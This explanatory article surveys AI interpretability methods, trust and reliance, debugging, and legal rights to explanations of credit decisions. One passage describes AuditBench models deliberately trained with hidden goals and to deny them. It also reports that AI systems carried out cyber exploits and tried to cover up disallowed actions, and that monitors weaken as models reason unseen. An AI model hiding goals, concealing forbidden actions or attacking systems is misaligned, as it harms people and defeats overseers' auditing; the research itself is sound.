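# Interpretability methods for trusting and debugging AI models: benefits, limits and costs

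## What interpretability methods are, and what trust and debugging ask of them

Interpretability methods are techniques that show people why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs. A model is a computer system that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a typed question, into an output, such as a decision, a diagnosis or an answer. Much of this field is also called explainable AI. People who act on a model's advice use these methods mainly to judge when to follow it, while developers use them mainly to find and fix the causes of a model's errors. Researchers disagree about how well the methods serve either purpose.

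### Why a trained model is hard to explain

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. If a bank's program rejects every applicant who earns less than a certain amount, a programmer can find, read and change the line of code that sets that amount. A trained model has no such line. Its developers choose a general form, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, or parameters, at each one. They then run a training procedure that compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A network trained on old loan records may end up with something that works like an income rule or a postcode rule, without anyone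 having chosen between them.

A developer can inspect all of a model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, and can record its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes each input. But seeing these numbers doesn't help much in understanding the model. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that activations carry rich information about what a language model is computing, but that people can't understand them as lists of raw numbers. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares building such a model to growing a plant: the grower sets the conditions, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict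 or explain. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. But when a language model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, nobody can say at a precise level why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

Developers can and do test the model, but tests cover only a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using coincidental patterns that easily fail on new data. In the loan example, if low incomes and certain postcodes always go together in the bank's records, a model that uses income and a model that uses postcode will agree on every test case drawn from those records. They will disagree when a well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes applies.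 An interpretability method is supposed to let people tell the two models apart before that happens.

### Three families of method

Interpretability methods fall into three families:

- A post-hoc explanation accounts for the outputs of a model that has already gone through training and that nobody designed for human understanding, most often by scoring each part of the input for how much it pushed the output up or down.
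- A readable model has a form that a person can follow directly, such as a short rule list or a sum of plotted curves.
- Inspection of a large model's internals means reading, and often altering, its activations or parameters to work out what information they hold and how the network uses it.

Suppose a model rejects a mortgage application. A post-hoc method such as LIME or SHAP might produce a list of scores in which income counted heavily against the applicant and length of employment counted slightly in their favour. If the model were a readable points system, the loan officer could add up the points by hand and reach the same decision. A researcher inspecting a network's internals might instead check whether its activations contain an estimate of the applicant's ethnicity, which was not on the form.

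These are different kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues note that scores for the parts of an input indicate which parts matter, but not how the network computes the output from them. A researcher who finds a piece of information in the activations still has to change or delete the relevant activations, and see whether the output changes, to establish that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues say that this kind of causal analysis supports the strongest claims but is resource-intensive and often incomplete.

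The families overlap somewhat. Researchers can compute attribution scores for a network's inner layers as well as for its inputs. Concept bottleneck models are hybrids. They are neural networks whose designers force the computation through concepts that people named in advance, which makes part of an otherwise opaque network readable.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Supporters of interpretability often say that it builds trust, without separating how a person feels about a machine from what the person does with it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, makes this distinction. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over the task or following the advice. Each can occur without the other. An operator may trust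 an automatic system but have no time to engage it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept an AI system's advice despite reservations about the system.

Lee and See argue that people's trust in a machine should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do. They describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* also trusted automation too much. They did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust can also be a problem, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them.

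The corresponding standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist that researchers have to measure this case by case. Total accuracy can hide the difference between users. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 90 of them. One user accepts everything and makes 90 correct decisions. Another accepts 85 of the 90 good recommendations, wrongly rejects the other five, and catches five of the ten bad ones, which also makes 90 correct decisions. The first user over-relied on the model every time it was wrong and was merely complying with the system, to use Raees and Papangelis's description. If the model's accuracy later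 drops to 60 per cent, so does the first user's. The second user has at least some ability to tell good advice from bad, and an explanation would have to improve that ability.

Three groups need to rely on models in this way, each for different decisions. Users who act on a model's advice, such as loan officers or doctors, decide about one case at a time, usually quickly. People affected by those decisions may never see the model, and they want grounds for accepting or contesting the outcome. Amodei mentions mortgage assessment as a field where the law requires explainable decisions, so opaque models cannot legally be used there. Developers who release a model have to judge its behavior across all the cases where it will be used, including ones nobody has thought of.

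One kind of explanation is unlikely to serve all three. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should say who is meant to act on an explanation and what decision it should support. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and gets little from a list of the pixels that mattered. A policymaker needs a summary of the whole system's fairness or compliance.

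### Debugging: four steps and three kinds of fault

Debugging may be the more common use in practice. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), the people who use explanations of deployed models are mostly engineers and scientists looking for faults. The meaning of a fault, or "bug", is less settled for models than in ordinary programming. In their survey of work on language-processing systems, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that some researchers use the word for mistakes in the code and others for particularly damaging or inexplicable test errors. They define a bug broadly as contamination anywhere in the learning or prediction process that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors.

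Researchers also disagree about where debugging ends. Some stop once they have found the cause of an error, while others think the job includes fixing it. Debugging in the fuller sense means noticing a fault, finding its cause, repairing it, and checking the repair. Amodei compares this to a doctor who uses a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and then orders another scan to see how the treatment is going.

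Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey describes a case that covers the whole debugging cycle. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues took a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Its training posts were full of accidental clues, such as punctuation marks that appeared more often under one topic because of the habits of the people who posted there. A classifier that relies on such marks will do badly on other people's writing. Ribeiro's team recruited ordinary crowdworkers and showed them how much weight each word had carried in the predictions for ten posts. The workers picked out words that should not have mattered, and the team deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They repeated this for three rounds, and after every round the classifier did better on text from outside its training set. The workers needed to understand the topics but not how the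 classifier functioned, so the developers of a model that sorts medical records would have to ask doctors instead.

The four steps do not strictly require an interpretability method. A failed test can reveal a fault, and a developer can sometimes fix it by gathering better data and retraining, without learning the cause. The argument for explanations rests mainly on the second step. Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot show where they come from or how to fix them in a principled way. Whether developers need to know the cause to fix a fault may well depend on the fault.

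*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives in use. Sorting them by the problem the developer faces is more useful for comparing interpretability methods.

Bad data is the most familiar problem. Some training examples may be mislabeled, there may be too few of them, or they may leave out a kind of case that later comes up in use. A developer who finds the problem can correct or remove the bad examples, or collect the missing ones.

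A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Engineers say that a model relying on one is right for the wrong reasons. The punctuation marks were one example. Another was a copyright tag that an image classifier used to identify pictures of horses. Testing can miss a shortcut like this because, if the test pictures come from the same collection, they will have the tag too and the model will score highly.

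People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, are concerned with unwanted goals. Loosely speaking, a model has an unwanted goal when it consistently acts towards an end its developers did not intend. To study the problem, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have concealed behaviours of this type, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, opposition to AI regulation, and a habit of deferring to users, and then trained the models not to admit to them. These behaviours were planted deliberately, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that the need for root-cause investigation is growing as a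 result. Developers cannot rely on a model's ordinary answers to reveal faults like these.

### What a good method has to achieve

An explanation is useful for either purpose only if it is true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. People easily confuse it with plausibility. A picture highlighting the horse's head would have satisfied most viewers as an explanation of the horse classifier, but it would have been false. A user who believed it would have relied on the classifier too much, and a developer who believed it would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Explanations must also meet other requirements. Barez and colleagues propose a five-part framework, which the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* lists in plain language: how accurately an explanation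 identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains the behaviour, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. These requirements can conflict, as a complete account of a large network would be far too long for anyone to understand.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read or change its internals. Starting a chatbot's reply with chosen words to see how it continues is a black-box technique, and using a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into separate concepts is a white-box one. This division is separate from the one into three families, since some post-hoc explanations need only the ability to vary the input and record the output. Companies keep the internals of many of the most powerful models private,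 so outside investigators can use only black-box tools on them. Lindsey also sees a growing weakness in black-box monitors, which read a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Even a faithful explanation may make no difference to what anyone does, so some researchers measure uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. In *AuditBench*, the investigator is a language model that can hold ordinary conversations with one of the 56 trained models and must then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues run the investigator 16 times on each model with conversation alone, then 16 times with each extra tool. The difference in success rates is the tool's uplift. For advice, uplift is how much better people do when they see a model's recommendation with an explanation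 than when they see the recommendation alone. Much of the field has not yet been tested against this demanding standard. Barez and colleagues say the belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is widely assumed and largely untested.

Researchers disagree about what to do about opaque models. Some would explain a trained model's individual decisions, some would replace it with a model simple enough to read, some would study its internal workings, and some would rely on tests instead of explanations. They disagree about whether explanations are true to the model, help people judge when to rely on it, and expose faults that testing misses. They also disagree about whether knowing the cause of a fault helps to repair it, and about what all of this costs.

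## The case for explaining a trained model's individual decisions

A bank with an accurate but opaque model can keep the model and add a tool that explains its decisions one at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such tool, LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced another, SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. A bank that gives up accuracy for a readable model refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more who will not. Some tasks hardly allow a readable model. A points system with five to ten features may work for a medical risk score, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unsuitable for sorting text. An explanation tool that works on any model also lets a developer compare two very different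 models in the same way, and it keeps working when a new model replaces the old one.

Explanations also let people use knowledge that a test score leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses flu. Its explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this with what she knows about the disease and the patient. In one real dataset, patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. This is very hard to spot in the raw data, but a developer who sees "patient ID" at the top of an explanation will know that something is wrong.

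Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match the model's behaviour for inputs close to the one in question. A simple formula may describe a complicated model well enough around one applicant, just as a street map can treat a town as flat although the Earth is round. The drawback is that a feature that matters for this applicant may not matter for most others.

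### LIME: a simple model of one decision

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it is a black-box tool and works on any model. Suppose that a classifier has labelled an online post as coming from a forum on atheism. LIME explains the label in five steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are the words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
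2. It perturbs the input, making thousands of copies that each lack a random selection of the parts. Words disappear from a text, and patches of an image turn grey.
3. It queries the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its nearness to the original. A copy that lacks one word counts almost fully, while a copy that lacks most of them counts for little.
5. It fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, which has to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as it can.

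The weights in that sum are the explanation. If the outputs fall sharply whenever a certain word is missing, that word gets a large positive weight. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the input, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ sums the squared differences between $f$ and $g$ over all the copies, each weighted by its nearness $\pi_x$. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, it rules out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words. LIME picks the $g$ that minimizes the total, so the explanation is a compromise between matching the model and staying short enough to read.

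LIME has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation made of image patches cannot describe a rule such as labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because no single patch is responsible. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly even among very similar inputs, no weighted sum will fit, but LIME can measure how badly the sum fits and show this to the user. In tests on models simple enough that the features they used were known, LIME found more than 90 per cent of those features, though other researchers have since run harder tests of attributions.

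Judging a whole model takes more than one explanation, but a user has no time to read thousands. SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, therefore selects a few cases whose explanations cover as many of the important features as possible without repetition.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the newsgroup posts from their debugging experiment, using two classifiers that labelled posts as Christianity or atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, including their accidental clues, and the other on a cleaned version. On held-out posts from the same collection, the raw classifier was right 94.0 per cent of the time and the cleaned one 88.6 per cent. But on 1,638 separately gathered web pages about the two subjects, the raw classifier scored 57.3 per cent and the cleaned one 69.0. A developer who relied on accuracy on the held-out posts would have released the worse model. Crowdworkers who knew a little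 about religion and nothing about machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after comparing the two classifiers' explanations for a few posts. They did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME chose the posts.

### The husky and wolf experiment

The original evidence that explanations can correct people's trust is a small experiment in the same 2016 paper, which used a deliberately bad image classifier. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

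Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled one husky on snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and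 answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators checked which students had mentioned snow or the background in their answers.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row shows the stronger result. Thirteen more students found the cause of the fault, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the students were also much more certain of it. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. Every student also judged the same bad model, so the experiment could not measure appropriate reliance. An explanation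 that made people suspicious of every model would have scored just as well. Later user studies examined appropriate reliance.

### SHAP: dividing a score among the features

LIME requires its user to make several choices, such as how quickly the weight of a copy should fall with distance. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's developers made these choices by rule of thumb. They also noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature. To find the right numbers, they used the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

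A small loan model shows how this works. Let $A$ be 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and let $B$ be 1 if the applicant has no arrears and 0 if there are some. The model computes

$$\text{score}=10+20A+10B+30AB$$

The last term is a bonus for having both a steady income and no arrears. An applicant with both scores 70, and a reference applicant with neither scores 10. The task is to divide the 60-point gap between income and the clean record.

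One could start from the reference applicant and change one feature at a time. But the answer then depends on the order, because whichever feature changes second collects the bonus. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

| Order of the changes | Steady income adds | No arrears adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first, then arrears | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) | 60 |
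| Arrears first, then income | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) | 60 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 60 |

So SHAP credits 35 points to steady income and 25 to the absence of arrears. In effect, the two features split the bonus of 30 equally. For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a group of features that have already changed to the applicant's values. The expression in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the model's score $v$ when it changes next. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two features, each fraction is one half, and income gets ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so software usually has to estimate the sum, which takes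 some computing time.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these numbers, the Shapley values, is a proof that, given a rule for what it means to leave a feature out, no others meet three reasonable requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, as 10 + 35 + 25 adds up to 70. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the bank changes its model so that steady income adds at least as much as before in every situation, the credit for steady income must not go down. The original LIME does not meet all three, but Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the copies so that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values. They named the combination Kernel SHAP.

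A fair division of the score doesn't show how the score would change if one feature changed. The applicant with 70 points got 25 of them for having no arrears, but she would lose 40 and drop to 30 if she fell into arrears. The division also depends on the comparison. If the reference applicant has a steady income but is in arrears, and so scores 30, the whole 40-point gap is attributed to the clean record. SHAP usually compares against the model's average prediction over a set of data instead of one reference person, so the explanation tells an applicant why her score differs from that average. She can't fully interpret the numbers unless the bank tells her this.

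### Saliency maps for images

LIME groups an image's pixels into patches, but an older method works on individual pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to compute how sensitive a network's score for a class, such as "dog", is to each pixel in a given image. The method takes the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel's brightness, which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. Together these rates form the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network, like those developers already use in training, computes them all. Drawing the size of each rate as a heat map over the picture produces a saliency map. In the 2013 paper, these maps were good enough to help outline the object in a picture without a separate model trained for that job.

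Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the network's parameters. It also measures something different from SHAP. If we treat $A$ and $B$ in the loan formula as quantities that can vary a little, the gradient at the applicant with 70 points is 50 for income and 40 for the clean record, whereas SHAP gave 35 and 25. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each input moves slightly from the applicant's current value, and these rates need not add up to the 60-point gap. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that when a model is very confident, small changes hardly move its output, so the gradient is close to zero even for the features that matter most. A saliency map is therefore most useful to someone who can judge whether the highlighted region is relevant, such as a developer who sees that the map highlights the snow instead of the wolf.

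### Counterfactual explanations: what would have had to differ

People whom a model has turned down usually want to know specifically what would have changed the decision. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50, and an applicant with a steady income and some arrears scores 30. If she is compared with the reference applicant, who has arrears and no steady income, SHAP attributes 20 points to her income and none to her arrears, because both applicants have arrears. This is correct but doesn't help her. It would be far more useful to tell her that with no arrears she would have scored 70 and received the loan.

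Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different decision, ideally the smallest such change. A program finds this change by searching for an altered input that gets the desired output while staying as close as possible to the real one. A lender can use this method to explain a loan decision without revealing how the model works or requiring the applicant to understand it.

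Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions. The refused applicant learns that the arrears made the difference. She can dispute the record if the arrears are someone else's or she paid them off last year, and otherwise she knows to clear them before she applies again. A list of attribution scores is much less useful for contesting a decision or altering future ones, because she would have to guess how large a change would be enough.

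Counterfactual explanations also have drawbacks. There may be many changes that would have got an applicant the loan, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which to report. She can't act on being told that she would have got it if she were ten years older. The program that looks for the closest counterfactual also depends on a judgement about which changes count as small, such as whether an extra €3,000 of income is a bigger step than another year in the same job. Finally, a counterfactual describes the model as it was on the day of the decision, and the bank may have retrained it by the time the applicant has cleared her debts.

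### Legal rights to an explanation

The law requires reasons for some decisions, so lenders who use opaque models have a motive to explain them whether or not explanations improve anyone's judgement. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people who cannot see why an algorithm refused them credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions.

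The leading European case concerned a mobile phone contract in Austria at €10 a month. The operator turned the customer down after an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that the agency had not provided this information, and another court then asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to do in practice.

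The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is almost a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or the supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

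The ruling is encouraging for people who want to explain opaque models after the fact, because it does not require the model itself to be readable. But the words "actually applied" mean that a tidy explanation would not be enough if it misdescribed the model.

A lender cannot easily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign off the refusal. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, cites the EU Court of Justice's 2023 decision on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. In France, people refused credit after an automated analysis have also been able to ask for an explanation and a human review since 20 November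 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems in listed fields, including credit scoring, hiring and education. Wendehorst and Dorffner read it as somewhat wider than the GDPR right, because it covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the actual decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so people seeking explanations of credit decisions will probably rely mostly on the GDPR.

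It is not entirely clear when people can begin to use Article 86. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed some of the rules, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that it did not postpone Article 86, which therefore formally applies already. But the amendment did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, which takes effect for credit scoring and the other listed fields only on 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and that a bank needs neither to tell a customer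 why it refused her.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. These rules regulate the reasons rather than the type of model, so Amodei's remark that opaque models cannot legally be used for mortgages is true only if nobody can extract accurate reasons from them.

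A notice under Regulation B is closer to a short feature attribution than to a counterfactual, because the lender may name a factor without saying how much it would have had to change. Under the official commentary, a lender using a scoring system may choose the factors by comparing the applicant's points on each one with the average among all applicants or among those who only just passed. SHAP requires the same choice of reference. Compared with an approved applicant who scored 70, the woman with a steady income and some arrears is 40 points short entirely because of the arrears, so the bank would have to give her that reason.

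## The case for models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argue for using models that people can read when making high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical treatment, bail and credit. With such a model, a bank could give accurate reasons for every loan it refuses, because its loan officers could read the reasons directly from the model.

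### Why a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong

Many post-hoc explanations are second, simpler models that imitate the opaque one, as LIME's weighted sums do around a single input. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against them roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation agreed with the opaque model on every input, it would do the same job and be readable too, so nobody would need the opaque model.
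2. Anyone who still needs the opaque model must therefore have an explanation that disagrees with it on some inputs.
3. Users cannot tell which inputs those are. If an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which one.
4. Users therefore cannot rely on the explanation, and it gives them no good grounds for relying on the model behind it.

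A simple model can also match another model's outputs without using the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

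The four steps do not rule out every post-hoc explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have scored 70 with no arrears, it can check this by running the opaque model itself on the altered application, without building a simpler model to stand in for it. Rudin replies that such statements give too little information for serious decisions. A judge may need to combine a risk score with something outside the database, such as the circumstances of the crime. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and decide how much to allow for it.

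### Additive models

The simplest readable models give a fixed number of points for each feature, or for each unit of it, which is often too crude. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where risk should change by the same amount with every year of age. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off.

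A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also includes a few pairs of features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

In their main example, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the probability that a patient with pneumonia will die. Each $x_j$ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and the curve $f_j$ converts it into points. $P$ is a short list of pairs of facts that get a joint term, and $\beta_0$ is every patient's starting score. The function $g$ converts the probability into the total score $s$, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it back, so a score of −2.2 means a 10 per cent risk and a score of 0 means 50 per cent.

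A doctor reads the model by looking at its curves. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 points up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient starts from −2.2 and no other factor changes the score, the predicted risk is about 8 per cent at age 40 and 14 per cent at 86. The curves are the model's computation, so no second model is needed to explain it.

The pairs of features cover cases where the effect of one depends on the other. Among patients without cancer, the predicted risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A heat map with age on one axis and cancer on the other can show this, but two separate curves can't. The training program fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs that account for the remaining errors. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. With one curve for each of the 46 features,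 that made 56 graphs.

Reading the graphs can also reveal problems in the data. The heart rate curve was oddly flat, showing no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Apparently the dataset used zero for every heart rate that staff considered normal.

### The pneumonia case

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But another team on the project trained a model made of readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

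The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

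A test on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk would have scored better. The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining. They rejected the network anyway because they could not tell what else it had learned. For instance, it might have given pregnant women a low risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression, a readable model that gives each feature a fixed weight, which let them simply change the weight for asthma.

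Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model's graphs again showed a drop for patients with asthma. They also showed drops for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

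The additive model was at least as accurate as opaque models. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the AUC for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
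|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences on the pneumonia task are small. The comparison doesn't include a new neural network, but the one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so it performed roughly as well as the best additive model. The hospital would have given up little or no accuracy by using a model that let it see the asthma pattern.

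The case depends on a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous. The graph shows that the model lowers its risk estimate for asthmatics, but not why or whether this is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model right for an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but wrong for deciding on treatment.

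### Editing a curve

Because an additive model only adds up its terms, a person can change one curve and leave the rest as they were. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so even deleting one does not shift the overall level of predicted risk. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets doctors and data scientists do this on screen. A doctor on their team used it to help repair the pneumonia model:

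- The risk fell sharply after the age of 100, to the level of someone 30 years younger. The team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients.
- The risk jumped between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.
- Asthma lowered the risk. The team set its effect to zero, although asthma probably ought to raise it.

After each edit, the tool shows the change in accuracy and which patients are affected. The repair for patients over 100 changed accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients. Most of those affected were women, because women live longer. The accuracy figure is of little use for the asthma repair, because the sample contains the same effect of intensive care that the repair is meant to remove. Doctors have to judge that repair using their medical knowledge.

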